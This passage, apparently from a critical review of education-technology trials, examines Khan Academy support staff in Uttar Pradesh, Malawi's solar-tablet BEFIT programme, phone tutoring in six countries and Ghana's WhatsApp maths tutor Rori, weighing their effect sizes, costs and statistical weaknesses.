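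Oreopoulos, Keyes-Krysakowski and Agarwal (2026), in *How In-School Supervised Ed-Tech Support Produces Massive Learning Gains*, attribute this to several ordinary obstacles. Internet and power supplies were unreliable, and registering a class took time. Above all, teachers kept putting the programme off because they had others to run and no particular reason to believe in this one.

For the next school year, the researchers took 83 of the schools and randomly chose 28 to receive a "lab-in-charge", a part-time worker whose only job was to make Khan Academy happen. They recruited most of these workers through advertisements in local newspapers. Each one worked two to four days a week, and the job included:

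- holding two sessions a week for every class in grades 6 to 8, as a compulsory part of the timetable
- helping with registration and teaching pupils to use the tablets
- reporting power and internet faults to the head teacher and the research team, so that someone fixed them
- watching for pupils who had switched to games
- assigning exercises, coordinating these with the mathematics teacher, and following pupils' progress
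- encouraging regular practice, with certificates, medals and earphones for pupils who kept up a weekly streak, and promoting practice at home during the winter break.

The other 55 schools kept their tablets, their accounts and the advice to practise for 120 minutes a week. Both groups in Uttar Pradesh thus had access to the same free platform, but only one had somebody whose job was to get pupils to use it, so access cannot explain a difference between them. In the other trials, access itself differed. Schools in Rajasthan that won the draw got laptops, software, an assistant and a new timetable together, while schools that lost got none of them. The Peruvian trials compared schools with laptops to schools with few or none.

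Use rose from 7.2 to 47.4 minutes a week, and mathematics scores rose by 0.44 SD in 31 weeks. The researchers emphasise these figures, which exclude six schools where pupils seem to have cheated on the first test, some of whom finished implausibly fast. That is a defensible reason to drop a school. However, four of the six were programme schools that later gave up on the software because they lacked devices, a connection or support, so dropping them removes most of the programme's failures.

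| | All schools with a final test | Without the six suspected of cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Schools | 80 | 74 |
| Programme schools that gave up | 5 of 28 | 1 of 24 |
| Weekly use, programme schools | 39.6 minutes | 47.4 minutes |
| Weekly use, comparison schools | 7.1 minutes | 7.2 minutes |
| Effect of assignment | 0.33 SD | 0.44 SD |
| Effect of use | 0.40 SD | 0.46 SD |

A ministry should plan on an effect of about 0.33 SD, since some of its schools will also have broken tablets and no signal. The 95 percent interval runs from about 0.11 to 0.54 SD, so the true effect could be modest or very large.

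About 45 percent of enrolled pupils did not take the final test, probably because many had left the boarding schools. The share was similar in both groups, so the comparison is probably fair, but it covers only the pupils who stayed. Agarwal works for Khan Academy, though an outside agency wrote the tests and outside staff supervised them.

#### More than minutes

The extra time probably doesn't fully explain the result. Across all 80 schools, the programme added about 17 hours per pupil over the 31 weeks, and scores rose by 0.33 SD, or almost 0.2 SD for every ten hours. In Rajasthan, ten hours on Mindspark was associated with a gain of 0.07 SD. The two trials used different tests and pupils, so the comparison is rough, but the gap is large enough to need some explanation.

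One possible explanation is that the new staff made each hour of practice more effective as well as adding hours. Pupils in the programme schools mastered about one more skill per hour of practice than the few pupils who practised in the other schools. The staff started with exercises on units that the teacher had just finished, spent about six weeks on courses that filled gaps from earlier grades, and then had pupils take unit tests and practise whatever they had got wrong. Mindspark's algorithm does much of this automatically, but in Uttar Pradesh a part-time worker did it with a simpler platform. Oreopoulos and colleagues point to an older Indian programme with even simpler software, in which two supervised hours a week at a shared computer raised fourth-graders' mathematics scores by 0.47 SD.

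Another possible explanation is practice outside lessons. Of the 37 extra minutes of mathematics a week in the main sample, 15 came after school hours or in the holidays. The two groups had the same timetable, but the programme pupils did more mathematics in total, which is easier in boarding schools than in day schools. The medals, the earphones and the attention of an enthusiastic newcomer may also have helped.

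The trial therefore tested the implementation package as a whole. It does not show whether the fixed timetable slot, the fault reports, the choice of exercises or the earphones contributed most, so a state that wanted to save money would have to guess which to cut. The comparison schools were perhaps a little more neglected than usual, because nobody actively promoted Khan Academy there during the trial and some of the previous year's support lapsed. This is unlikely to have changed the result much, since most pupils had never logged in even with full support the year before.

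The closer link to the syllabus shows in the scores, with about a quarter of the gain coming from questions at the pupils' own grade level and the rest from questions one to three grades below. The test followed the official curricula but was not a school exam, so this doesn't prove that exam results would have risen. But it suggests that practice software doesn't have to abandon the grade's syllabus, as Mindspark largely did with its oldest pupils in Rajasthan.

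The programme cost $14 per pupil for the seven months, 61 percent of it for the workers' pay and training. If 0.8 SD counts as one learning-adjusted year, the 0.33 SD gain comes to about 2.9 such years per $100, close to the best programmes in the review by Angrist and colleagues. The same calculation for mathematics in Rajasthan, where the programme cost $78 over two years, gives about 0.35 years per $100. Most of that gap would remain if the Rajasthan figure left out the laptops, which made up about $22 of the $78. But the $14 covers getting a school to use equipment it already has, not buying the equipment. The researchers excluded seven schools at the start for reporting too little digital equipment, then lost five of the 28 programme schools to missing devices and dead connections. The part-time assistants could report these problems but not repair them.

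## Solar-powered tablets in Malawi

Missing tablets and dead connections caused the programme to fail in some schools in Uttar Pradesh. In Malawi, only about 11 percent of people have electricity and few schools have power or internet, so the government's tablet programme runs on solar power and works offline. The government wants the programme, Building Education Foundations through Innovation and Technology (BEFIT), to reach 3.8 million pupils in Standards 1 to 4, the first four grades, at about 6,000 public primary schools. Pupils use onecourse, adaptive reading and mathematics software from the British non-profit onebillion. Imagine Worldwide, a non-profit working in the United States and Africa, helps the government run BEFIT and has also done much of the research on it.

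The Nation's *Tablets transform early learning* describes a school in Zomba where pupils wash their hands, take off their shoes and sit on a mat while teachers hand out tablets and headphones. On the screen, a cartoon guide named Alefa leads each child through lessons in Chichewa, the main language of the early grades, according to *BEFIT (Building Education Foundations through Innovation and Technology)* from Malawi's Ministry of Education. There is also an English version. Children do sums, complete patterns, read stories and collect stars for correct answers. Teachers supervise and help with the device but do not give the lesson. At a school for deaf children in Thyolo, teachers translate the spoken instructions into sign language.

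Solar panels on the school roof charge batteries, which recharge the tablets overnight in a locked cabinet. The makers assembled the tablets with screws so that a technician can replace a broken part. The lessons are stored on the tablets, so a session can continue if the internet connection fails. Most AI tutors send each message to a remote server, so they would not work on these tablets without a connection.

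The Government of Malawi says each tablet serves five pupils for an hour each per day, but pupils have had much less time than that in practice. In 2023–24 the official timetable allowed three half-hour sessions a week, and handing out and collecting the tablets took about ten minutes of each session. A child who attended all three got about an hour of practice a week.

### What $7 covers

Imagine Worldwide's *Building Education Foundations through Innovation & Technology* (2025), a brochure on the programme, puts the cost at under $7 per child a year, with the price of the equipment spread over its useful life. The Valhalla Foundation, a philanthropy, gives a figure of under $8, which it says covers hardware, software, accessories, power, shipping and implementation. It does not list teachers' time. Donors pay for the equipment, and the government is supposed to take over the running costs,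 which Imagine Worldwide estimates at under $3 per child a year.

The budget for the rollout implies a higher cost. An earlier brochure, Imagine Worldwide's *Building Education Foundations through Innovation & Technology* (2023), gives a total of about $220 million over seven years for 15.2 million pupil-years of use, or about $14.50 per pupil-year. Most of the difference from the $7 figure probably comes from equipment that schools would still be using after the seven years, so that figure depends on how long tablets and batteries last in a Malawian classroom.

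### The early trials

The first trial took place in 2013 at one school in Lilongwe, the capital. Pitchford (2015), in *Development of early mathematical skills with a tablet intervention*, randomly divided 318 pupils into three groups. One group used onebillion's mathematics apps for 30 minutes a day over eight weeks, another used tablets with music, drawing and hairdressing games, and a third had ordinary lessons. The tablet pupils sat in a room of 25 instead of a class of 70 to 80 and took most of the tests on tablets, so the games group was a useful comparison. In Standards 2 and 3, pupils with the mathematics apps improved more than both other groups, so neither the smaller class nor practice with the device explains the gain. The Standard 3 pupils who used these apps also did better when tested on paper.

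*Two-year RCT of EdTech in Malawi* (Levesque, Bardack and colleagues, 2022) puts that gain at 0.63 SD and cites a 14-week study in which literacy scores rose by 0.42 SD. In a later eight-month trial, the gains were 0.34 SD in literacy and between 0.15 and 0.29 SD in mathematics. The smaller gain in mathematics may be partly due to the tests. Pitchford designed the tablet tests used in 2013 and onebillion programmed them, whereas the later trial used standard early-grade assessments.

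Even with an effect of 0.34 SD, few pupils learned to read. Researchers on these trials count how many pupils reach "emergent or fluent" reading, a level based on how fast and accurately a child reads a passage aloud. After eight months, 9.1 percent of the Standard 2 pupils with tablets had reached it, compared with 6.4 percent of those without, according to Imagine Worldwide's *Building Education Foundations through Innovation & Technology (BEFIT)* (2024).

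Meanwhile, onecourse had done well in a setting with no school. The Global Learning XPRIZE was an international competition for software with which children could teach themselves to read, write and do arithmetic. The organisers tested five programs for 15 months with out-of-school children in remote Tanzanian villages, and onebillion shared the prize in 2019. Pitchford and Levesque (2024) report in *Generation and synthesis of evidence for the efficacy of onecourse technology* that children who used onecourse learned more than children who used three of the four rival programs. But about 40 percent of the children who used onecourse still could not read a single word of a connected text.

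This is much better evidence than Negroponte's Cambodian village that children can learn from a device without a teacher. It is weak evidence of how much the software adds in a school, because these children did not miss any lessons to use it.

### Two years in two schools

In October 2019 Levesque and colleagues began a longer trial at two deliberately chosen government schools near Lilongwe, one urban and one on the outskirts. Neither had electricity, and classes held up to 100 children. A lottery assigned 578 Standard 2 pupils to the literacy software, the mathematics software or ordinary lessons only. Pupils assigned to software left other lessons for 40 minutes a day to work in a separate room with 60 solar-charged iPads. Teachers took turns supervising them.

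Schools closed from March to October 2020 because of COVID-19, and again from January to April 2021 because of a second wave and a teachers' strike. Pupils therefore had the software for 13 months instead of the planned 16. The trial's registration, *Unlocking Talent in Malawi* (2020), describes an eight-month study ending in July 2020, whereas the 2022 reports describe it as a two-year trial from the start. Extending a study interrupted by a pandemic is reasonable, but the researchers had not publicly committed to the later end date before they began.

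Being assigned to use the tablets raised scores by 0.37 SD in literacy and 0.54 SD in mathematics. For pupils who attended at least half of the sessions, the researchers estimate gains of 0.47 and 0.65 SD, though such a cut-off tends to inflate the effect of use. About a fifth of the pupils had left by the end, slightly more of them from the comparison group. Imagine Worldwide converts the literacy gain to 4.2 months of extra learning, which is a conservative figure. The conversion rates Google used for Sierra Leone would give 1.8 to 2.5 years for the same gain.

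By the end, 29 percent of the literacy group had reached emergent or fluent reading, and 72 percent of the mathematics group had reached the equivalent level in mathematics. Levesque and colleagues contrast these figures with 9 and 19 percent in the eight-month trial. Much of the improvement must come from the children being older, since about half of the comparison group also reached the mathematics level. That level was measured by a single exercise in completing number patterns. A fairer measure is the share of pupils who could not read any words of a passage, which was about 40 percent with the software and 60 percent without it. So about a third of the children who would otherwise have read nothing could read at least one word.

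*Impacts of a 2-year education technology program on early primary learning* (2022), a technical report, warns that results from two hand-picked schools do not generalise to all of Malawi's primary schools. It recommends expanding the programme in stages and evaluating it at a larger scale.

### The national programme

The government decided in 2022 to take the software to every public primary school. It had evidence from the trials and from an economic study, the Copenhagen Consensus Center's *Malawi Priorities*, which estimated that each kwacha spent on tablet learning would return 106 kwacha in pupils' future income. Malawi's education minister has cited that estimate as one reason for the expansion. The estimate relies on an assumed link between learning and earnings, because no one had followed onecourse pupils into work.

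BEFIT started in 500 schools in the 2023–24 school year, in some of the most rural and under-served districts. Imagine Worldwide tested pupils in 60 of them. Over the year, the share of pupils reading at an emergent or fluent level rose from 6 to 18 percent, and the share at that level in mathematics rose from 11 to 29 percent. The researchers applied the Standard 2 benchmark to all four grades, and 44 percent of Standard 4 pupils still fell short of it in reading.

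These rises include whatever the children learned in ordinary lessons, because the study had no schools without tablets. Imagine Worldwide instead compared 261 schools that had started in September with 239 that started in January. Pupils in the September schools improved slightly more, but the differences were not statistically significant. Both groups had tablets by then, so the comparison tested the effect of about ten extra hours of use. The two groups differed in other ways too, because schools with suitable infrastructure had started first.

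Imagine Worldwide also argues that the gains match those in earlier trials. This is roughly true of average literacy scores, which rose by 6.6 percentage points among Standard 2 pupils in BEFIT schools, compared with 8 points for pupils with tablets and 4 points for pupils without them in the eight-month trial. But only 2.3 percent of the BEFIT pupils reached emergent or fluent reading, compared with 6.4 percent of the pupils without tablets in that trial. The BEFIT schools were more remote, so these comparisons can't show whether the tablets worked.

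There is good reason to expect smaller effects than in the two-year trial, because pupils practised less. Pupils in that trial averaged 101 hours on one subject over 13 months. Those in the September BEFIT schools averaged 31 hours over nine months, with about 18 on literacy and 12 on mathematics. Per month, that is about a quarter as much practice in reading and a sixth as much in mathematics. More encouragingly, Imagine Worldwide's researchers ran a five-month trial in Tanzania in which pupils spent only 16 hours on literacy. The share reaching emergent or fluent reading rose by 7.5 percentage points among pupils with tablets and 4.3 points among those without.

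The programme has grown more slowly than its planners intended:

| School year starting | Pupils in the 2023 plan | Pupils in the government's later timetable | Pupils reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | 250,000 | 300,000 | about 250,000 to 277,000 |
| September 2024 | 850,000 | 600,000 | just over 600,000 |
| September 2025 | 1.55 million | 1.37 million | almost 690,000 |
| September 2026 | 2.24 million | 2.10 million | not yet reported |

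The latest total comes from Mundo Negro's *Más allá de la tecnología* (September 2026), which also reports that 166,000 tablets have been distributed. The Nation puts the number of schools at just over 1,000. The Nation's *Primary education project boosts literacy in Kasungu* reports that 92 of the district's 394 primary schools have the programme and that an education official there complained of damaged tablets.

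A shortage of money is one likely reason for the slow growth. By early 2025, Imagine Worldwide had reported raising about $50 million of the $220 million. That included a grant of $15.2 million, according to the Global Partnership for Education's *Program document for a multiplier grant to Malawi* (2024). The ministry still expects to reach every school by 2030, but *Imagine Worldwide* (2025), a page from the Audacious Project, one of the funders, gives a goal of just over 70 percent of Malawi's primary schools by then.

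### The trial at scale

In April 2026, economists led from the University of Chicago registered the first large trial of the programme. Gray-Lobe and colleagues (2026), in *Last Mile Education Technology*, assigned whole schools by lottery:

- 221 schools carry on without BEFIT.
- 100 schools schedule 150 minutes a week on the software.
- 25 schools schedule 300 minutes, although another part of the registration gives about 240.

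The schools in the programme started in August 2025. The researchers planned the first follow-up tests in about 250 of the schools for June 2026. The trial runs until January 2028.

Because the study covers schools in 11 districts, the researchers can estimate what BEFIT adds with the usual staff, timetable and crowding of a national programme. They will also track grade promotion and dropout in schools with and without the programme, so they can check head teachers' reports that tablets improve attendance. Later rounds will include new pupils who start after Imagine Worldwide has handed management to the government, which will let the researchers test whether the gains last after the handover, as none of the earlier trials could.

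The trial has a four-in-five chance of detecting an average effect of 0.12 SD across all 125 programme schools. It will be much less precise about whether 300 minutes works better than 150, because only 25 schools are on the longer schedule. It also leaves out the hardest places, since schools needed a roof that could carry solar panels and a location that Imagine Worldwide could reach. Only 441 of the 574 schools first drawn qualified. Because the comparison schools get no solar power, the researchers cannot separate the effect of the software from that of electricity.

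### Expanding before the results

Joe Wolf, co-chief executive of Imagine Worldwide, defended early expansion in an interview with International Education News, arguing that small pilots exhaust governments that need large solutions. He has a point, since a study in two schools cannot show whether a ministry can charge, repair and replace 166,000 tablets, and with each year of delay another group of children goes through Standard 1 without tablets.

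The low price also makes the risk easier to justify. Suppose the true effect after one year is only 0.12 SD, the smallest that the new trial can reliably detect. At 0.8 SD per learning-adjusted year and $7 per child, that is about 2.1 learning-adjusted years per $100, not far below the supervised programme in Uttar Pradesh. At the rollout's average cost of $14.50 per child, it is about 1.0. If the effect is close to zero, as with Peru's laptops, the money is wasted at either price, and the government will have taken on running costs for millions of children.

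Malawi could have expanded the programme and tested it at the same time. It could not equip 6,000 schools at once, so some had to wait anyway. If the government had chosen the first 500 by lottery from eligible schools in the poorest districts, it could have compared them with those still waiting and had results by late 2024. Imagine Worldwide put off a large trial until the third year so that it could fix early problems before the programme was judged. That was reasonable, but it meant that nearly 1,000 schools received tablets before anyone had set up a proper comparison.

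The delay in the rollout has made that decision less damaging. More than four-fifths of the intended pupils still had no tablets in September 2026, so the results can still affect most of the spending. The most useful finding for the ministry may be about the timetable, since adding sessions on a school's existing tablets costs far less than equipping another school.

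## Tutoring by phone call in six countries

Phone tutoring needs only a basic mobile phone, whereas Malawi first had to equip each school with tablets, batteries and solar panels. More than 70 percent of households in low-income countries have access to a mobile phone, while fewer than 15 percent have internet access. A tutor calls the family once a week and spends about 20 minutes on arithmetic with one child. Researchers first tested this in Botswana in 2020, when COVID-19 closed the schools, and then in India, Kenya, Nepal, the Philippines and Uganda. The tutors were human, but they talked with one pupil at a time, found out what the pupil could do and chose the next problem accordingly, as designers of AI tutors want software to do.

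### How a call works

The tutor rings a parent or other caregiver at an agreed time and asks for the child. The caregiver puts the phone on speaker and stays nearby, partly to help and partly so that the child isn't alone on the phone with a stranger. The tutor already knows the child's level from the week before. If the child can add but not subtract, the tutor explains subtraction in three or four steps, and they work through some problems together. The call ends with one "checkpoint" question. If the child gets it right, they start multiplication the following week. Otherwise they do more subtraction.

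The family also gets a weekly text message with practice problems for every level. An example message in *Building Resilient Education Systems* (Angrist, Ainomugisha and colleagues, 2023), the working paper on the five later trials, has 14 + 46 for addition, 23 × 3 for multiplication, and sharing ten apples between two friends for division.

### The first trial, in Botswana

Days before Botswana closed its schools in March 2020, staff of the charity Young 1ove, now called Youth Impact, collected 7,550 phone numbers from primary schools. They reached about 6,375 families, and 4,550 agreed to take part. *School's Out* (Angrist, Bergman and Matsheng, 2020) reports a trial that randomly split these families into three equal groups. One got calls and texts, one got only texts, and one got neither.

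After four months, children in the first group scored 0.12 SD higher than those who got neither. Texts alone made no difference on average. The estimated gain for families who took part in every session was 0.17 SD.

The calls often did not go as planned. The tutor had both child and caregiver on the line only about 45 percent of the time. In another 37 percent of calls, the tutor spoke to the caregiver alone and explained how to help the child with the problems sent by text message. Follow-up and logistics, such as waiting for parent and child to find somewhere to sit together, took up more than half of all calling time.

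The benefit also shrank once schools began to reopen. While they were closed, the calls cut the share of children who could not do any of the sums by 52 percent. By the end of the trial, with most children back in class part-time, the reduction was 31 percent. Families may have tired of the calls, but the calls may also have mattered most to children who had no other teaching.

### Five more countries

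*Mobile education builds resilience during shocks in five countries* (Angrist, Ainomugisha and colleagues, Nature, September 2026) reports on five further trials with 16,936 households. The trials used the same three groups, except in India, where no group got texts alone. The calls ran for eight weeks in most countries and for up to 12 in Kenya, though the working paper gives 16 weeks for Nepal. A few months after the calls stopped, the researchers tried to test a random subset of the children and reached about 76 percent of that subset.

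Across the five countries, calls plus text messages raised scores by 0.32 standard deviations (SD), and texts alone by 0.08 SD. The effect of the calls varied about tenfold between countries. The table combines estimates from the working paper with the school closures listed in J-PAL's *Phone-Based Tutoring to Support Learning during School Closures*.

| Country | Who made the calls | Schools during the trial | Calls plus texts | Texts alone |
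|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya | Pupils' own class teachers | Closed, then reopened | 0.09 SD | −0.02 SD |
| Nepal | Government teachers or charity tutors | Closed, then open on and off | 0.14 SD | 0.05 SD |
| India | Teachers at the pupils' schools | Partly closed | 0.21 SD | not tested |
| Philippines | Government teachers or charity tutors | Closed throughout | 0.45 SD | 0.09 SD |
| Uganda | Community volunteers | Closed throughout | 0.89 SD | 0.21 SD |

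During the trial in Uganda, the share of fourth-graders who could divide rose from 13 to 48 percent among those who got calls and fell from 17 to 10 percent in the comparison group. In the Philippines, a typhoon destroyed 4,000 classrooms during the trial, but children in the affected families took part in almost as many calls as the others.

School closures could explain the pattern in the table. Schools in Uganda and the Philippines stayed shut for about two years, so the comparison children had very little teaching, and even text messages helped a bit. But these were also the last two trials, and the tutors had improved. They taught at the child's actual level 51 percent of the time in Nepal, 65 percent in the Philippines and 82 percent in Uganda. Angrist and colleagues call this a learning curve and think it contributed to the larger gains. Since the later trials had both longer closures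 and teaching better matched to the child's level, we cannot tell from the results how much each contributed.

The Botswana researchers tested targeting separately by randomly choosing which families got problems matched to the child's level. Matching helped with place value and fractions. On the four basic operations, however, children gained 0.07 SD with matched problems and 0.17 SD without them. Angrist and colleagues suggest that tutors may already have been adjusting to what they heard from the child, and doing it better than the formal system did.

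Phone lessons had no effect on mathematics or reading scores in a trial with 4,399 pupils in Sierra Leone, reported in *Live tutoring calls did not improve learning during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Crawfurd, Evans and colleagues, 2023). Teachers called separately for each subject and followed a script about the week's educational radio broadcasts. In *How do we keep children learning when schools have to close?*, an Oxford University commentary, Angrist (2026) argues that phone lessons work only if they fit the child's level. The Sierra Leone result is consistent with that, but there are other possible explanations. Teachers made only about half of the planned calls, a third of the children offered calls never listened to the radio lessons, and the families had not volunteered, whereas those in Botswana had. So a weekly call from a teacher is not enough by itself, but this trial doesn't show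 what else is needed.

### Government teachers and charity tutors

Programmes that work when a charity runs them often fail when a ministry takes over. In Kenya, extra teachers on short contracts improved learning when a charity ran the programme, but the benefit faded when the government ran it. The researchers therefore tested phone tutoring by government teachers as well as by charity tutors in Nepal and the Philippines.

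Each child received a score from 0 to 4, with one level each for addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. Government teachers raised the average by 0.40 of a level and charity tutors by 0.30, a difference that could be due to chance. In Nepal alone, the government teachers' gain was large enough to distinguish from zero, but the charity tutors' gain was not. The comparison is less direct in the Philippines because the lottery for charity tutors picked households, while the one for government teachers picked whole grades within schools.

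This matters for expansion because a ministry already employs teachers in every district, whereas a charity would have to recruit and train thousands of tutors. In Nepal, 81 percent of the eligible mathematics teachers whom the researchers contacted wanted to take part, and half of those were chosen by lottery, so the result did not depend on a few hand-picked enthusiasts. Teachers who made the calls were later more likely to say they adjusted their feedback to each pupil's level, but nobody observed their lessons to check.

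These teachers had advantages that others may not have. Charities trained the trainers and supplied the materials, schools were closed for much of the time, and a part-time tutor had only about five pupils. In Sierra Leone, government teachers made 41 percent of their planned calls, compared with 59 percent for teachers employed by the organisation running the programme. According to J-PAL, the Indian state of Karnataka has committed to reaching more than a million pupils through government teachers. It is using the calls while schools are open, so its teachers will have to fit them around ordinary classes.

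### What $11 buys

The calls and texts cost about $11 per child. At 0.8 SD per learning-adjusted year, the average gain of 0.32 SD is 0.4 of a year, or 3.6 years per $100. This puts the programme among the ten most cost-effective of 150 in the review by Angrist, Evans, Filmer and colleagues. If the cost was the same everywhere, the gain per $100 would be about 1.0 years in Kenya, 1.6 in Nepal and 2.4 in India, where schools were at least partly open for some of the trial. Texts alone produced 41 years per $100 where they worked, mainly because they cost almost nothing, but they did not work in Kenya or Nepal.

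A ministry should check whose wages the $11 per pupil includes. A full-time tutor had about 20 pupils, so roughly $220 had to cover two months of the tutor's work, plus airtime, training and supervision. That might pay a volunteer's allowance, but in many countries it would cover only a small part of a teacher's salary. If teachers make the calls during hours the state already pays for, the extra spending may well be as low as $11 per pupil, but the teachers have less time for other work.

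### A short test, taken by phone

The main test had one question for each of the four operations, such as 52 + 39 or 65 ÷ 8, so a child could move up a quarter of the scale by learning one procedure. This probably helps explain how eight 20-minute calls, less than three hours in all, could raise scores by 0.32 SD. Pupils in Rajasthan who used Mindspark gained far less per hour, but they took a much broader test.

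The researchers also tested children on a problem the tutors had not taught, 3/8 + 4/8. The share who got it right rose from 21 to 27 percent, or about 0.16 SD, so some of the learning carried over to new material. But that problem takes little more than ordinary addition, and none of the tests covered reading. The researchers caution in the working paper that the cost-effectiveness figure is based on a few arithmetic questions and does not cover everything a child would learn in a year of school.

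Relatives could have helped children during the phone tests. To limit this, testers gave children two minutes per question, required them to explain their method, and counted an answer only if they were confident that nobody had helped. In Kenya, the researchers tested the same children by phone and in person and found no significant difference in average scores. They also set a riddle that needed effort but little arithmetic. Children who had received calls did no better on it than those who had not, so they were probably not just trying harder.

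Familiarity with answering by phone is harder to rule out, because children in the call group had spent weeks explaining sums to an adult over the phone and the comparison children had not. The Kenyan check compares average scores, so it doesn't show whether the advantage from the calls would be as large on a written test. Crawfurd and colleagues found that the testing method made no difference to their results, but those results showed no gain from the calls. They also cite studies in Kenya and Côte d'Ivoire in which children's phone scores matched their in-person scores only loosely or moderately.

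The researchers in the five-country study followed the analysis plan from Botswana instead of registering a new one. They had a single main outcome, which left little room to pick out favourable findings. They also waited a few months before testing, so the gains had lasted at least that long.

### A benchmark for AI tutors

An AI tutor offers much the same service as these calls, a one-to-one conversation about a problem at the pupil's level. Phone tutors did this for about $11 per child, on phones families already had, and improved arithmetic in all six countries. A ministry can reasonably ask what an AI tutor would add for its price. If schools are open, the relevant comparison is probably the gain of 0.1 to 0.2 SD found in Botswana, Kenya, Nepal and India. The average of 0.32 SD depends heavily on two countries where the comparison children had hardly any teaching.

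The benchmark applies only to basic arithmetic in the primary grades, so an AI tutor for reading or secondary-school mathematics would need a different one. The calls also reached many families who had no internet connection, which most AI tutors need.

A phone tutor also starts the lesson by ringing at an agreed time, and in a typical week 70 to 80 percent of families took part. A chatbot usually waits for the pupil to start, and many pupils may never do so, as happened at first with Khan Academy in Uttar Pradesh. Some of the benefit of phone tutoring may come from an adult ringing every week and expecting an answer, regardless of what the adult teaches.

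A Nigerian teacher with 54 pupils would need 18 hours a week to give each of them a 20-minute call, even if every family answered immediately. An AI tutor can talk to all 54 at the same time, so it could be better value than a phone tutor even if each conversation taught the child somewhat less.

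## A WhatsApp mathematics tutor in Ghana

Rori is a mathematics tutor that pupils text on WhatsApp. It automates some of what the phone tutors did by voice. Rising Academies, a network of schools founded in Sierra Leone in 2014, built Rori and tested it in its own schools in Ghana in 2023. Pupils gained 0.36 SD, and the researchers estimated the cost at about $5 per pupil. The version of Rori used in the trial did not write its own lessons, although people often cite the trial as evidence for AI tutors.

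### What the pupils were using

*Effective and Scalable Math Support* (Henkel, Horne-Robinson and colleagues, 2024), the report of the trial, describes a curriculum of more than 500 short lessons. Each has a brief explanation and a series of practice questions on one skill. A pupil who struggles with a question gets a hint and then a worked solution. The skills come from the Global Proficiency Framework, an international list of what children should be able to do in mathematics at each grade.

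Rori used AI mainly to interpret what pupils typed. A child asked for half of 14 might reply "7", "seven" or "i think its 7", and a program that accepted only exact matches would mark two of those wrong. Language processing let pupils answer in their own words instead of pressing buttons. The explanations and exercises were fixed, so Rori was closer to adaptive software with a chat window than to a chatbot that writes an explanation for each pupil.

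Rori was also less adaptive than Mindspark. At first it let pupils choose their own topics, Hannah Horne-Robinson of Rising Academies told Fischer (2025) in *5 Questions With The Developers Of The Math Chatbot Rori*. Many pupils did not know where to start, and some kept practising topics that were much too easy because they enjoyed being told they were right. The developers have since made Rori more prescriptive about the level each pupil works at.

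Rori's developers added free conversation with a language model after the trial. *Safe Generative Chats in a WhatsApp Intelligent Tutoring System* (Levonian and Henkel, 2024) describes a chat, generated by OpenAI's GPT-3.5, about "growth mindset", the idea that ability improves with practice. The developers tried it in classrooms in December 2023 and launched it two months later. The model asked pupils about something they had learned to do well and a mathematics topic they found hard, and then Rori moved them on to the ordinary lessons. The developers limited the chat to ten turns to keep it from straying far off topic.

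They also passed every message through a list of swear words and OpenAI's moderation model. A message that suggested self-harm, for example, would end the chat and alert staff. In the first 11 weeks, 8,168 pupils used the chat, and the researchers found nothing objectionable in GPT-3.5's messages. The filters flagged fewer than 8 in 10,000 messages. In 40 of the conversations that came close to being flagged, a pupil's message called for a correction, and in three of those 40 the model didn't give one. This is a good record for a short chat in which the model asks the questions, but the model did not teach any mathematics, so the record is not evidence that a model would explain fractions correctly.

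Rori now runs on Anthropic's model Claude. According to the company's customer case study, *Rising Academies’ chatbot tutors reach 150,000+ students across Sub-Saharan Africa with Claude*, Claude interprets pupils' answers, steers off-topic questions back to the lesson, and holds the conversations about mindset and goals. The lesson plans are still pre-written, although Rising Academies is developing more open-ended ones.

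Adesua, another WhatsApp tutor in Ghana, uses GPT-4 to answer pupils' questions, drawing on local textbooks and 33 years of national exam questions. ITWeb Africa's *WhatsApp AI tutor aids students* reports a six-month pilot in 2025 with 56 active users and a helpfulness score of 93.75 percent. A helpfulness score doesn't measure learning, so the best evidence on WhatsApp tutoring in Ghana still comes from the 2023 version of Rori.

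### The trial

Henkel and colleagues chose 11 Rising Academies schools with similar locations, pupils, curricula and teaching. A lottery assigned five to use Rori and six to continue without it. In the Rori schools, pupils got a phone for two 30-minute sessions a week during study hall, a supervised period for independent work. They worked through the lessons on their own, with teachers there to fix technical problems.

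The trial covered pupils in grades 3 to 8, or 3 to 9 according to another part of the paper. Pupils in every grade took the same 35-question test in early February 2023 and again in late August. The paper gives the interval as eight months, but it was a little under seven. The questions covered number skills and algebra at the level of grades 3 to 5.

| | Rori schools | Comparison schools |
|---|---|---|
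| Schools | 5 | 6 |
| Pupils who took the first test | 336 | 301 |
| Pupils who took both tests | 236 | 241 |
| Average on the first test | 20.3 | 20.2 |
| Average on the second test | 25.4 | 22.3 |
| Improvement | 5.1 | 2.1 |

Pupils with Rori improved by three more questions out of 35 than the comparison pupils, or 0.36 SD. Since the comparison pupils improved by only about two questions, Henkel and colleagues suggest that Rori added a year of schooling or more.

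The test may have understated the gain for older pupils, some of whom got every question right the first time and so could not raise their score. But its questions came from the same framework as Rori's lessons, which probably made a gain easier to achieve. The test also cannot show whether eighth-graders got better at eighth-grade mathematics.

### How certain the gain is

Henkel and colleagues report that a difference this large would occur by chance less than one time in a thousand. They calculated this as if the lottery had assigned each of the 477 pupils separately, but it assigned 11 whole schools. If one of the five Rori schools had an unusually good mathematics teacher that year, all 50 or so tested pupils there would have improved together, noticeably raising the Rori group's average for a reason unrelated to Rori.

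Statisticians correct for this with a figure called the intra-cluster correlation, which measures how alike pupils in the same group are. The entry for a follow-up study, AEA RCT Registry's *AI, implementation and academic outcomes in poor resource settings* (2024), gives it as 0.09 for the first test in the 2023 trial. With about 43 pupils per school, the usual formula is:

loss of precision = 1 + (pupils per school − 1) × correlation = 1 + 42 × 0.09 ≈ 4.8

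The 477 pupils therefore provide about as much information as 100 pupils assigned individually. Correcting for this widens the 95 percent interval from about 0.2 to 0.5 SD to roughly zero to 0.7 SD. The correction is approximate because pupils' improvement may vary between schools more or less than their starting scores did. The best estimate is still 0.36 SD, but the evidence is far weaker than the published significance level implies.

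Missing pupils are another reason for doubt. About 30 percent of pupils in the Rori schools and 20 percent in the comparison schools missed the second test, mostly because of irregular attendance. Henkel and colleagues argue that this does not affect their estimate because they measured each pupil's own improvement. That holds only if the missing pupils would have improved as much as the others, and children who often miss school may well learn less.

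A rough way to estimate how much the missing pupils could matter is to drop the one-eighth of comparison pupils who improved least, so that both groups are missing the same share. If improvements follow a bell curve, this shrinks the gap between the groups from three questions to about one and a half, or 0.19 SD. That is close to the worst case, and the missing pupils could instead have biased the result downwards.

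The paper also gives two different average first scores for pupils who took both tests, about 20 in one place and 22.3 in another, without explanation. The difference of about two questions is large compared with the whole effect, which is three questions.

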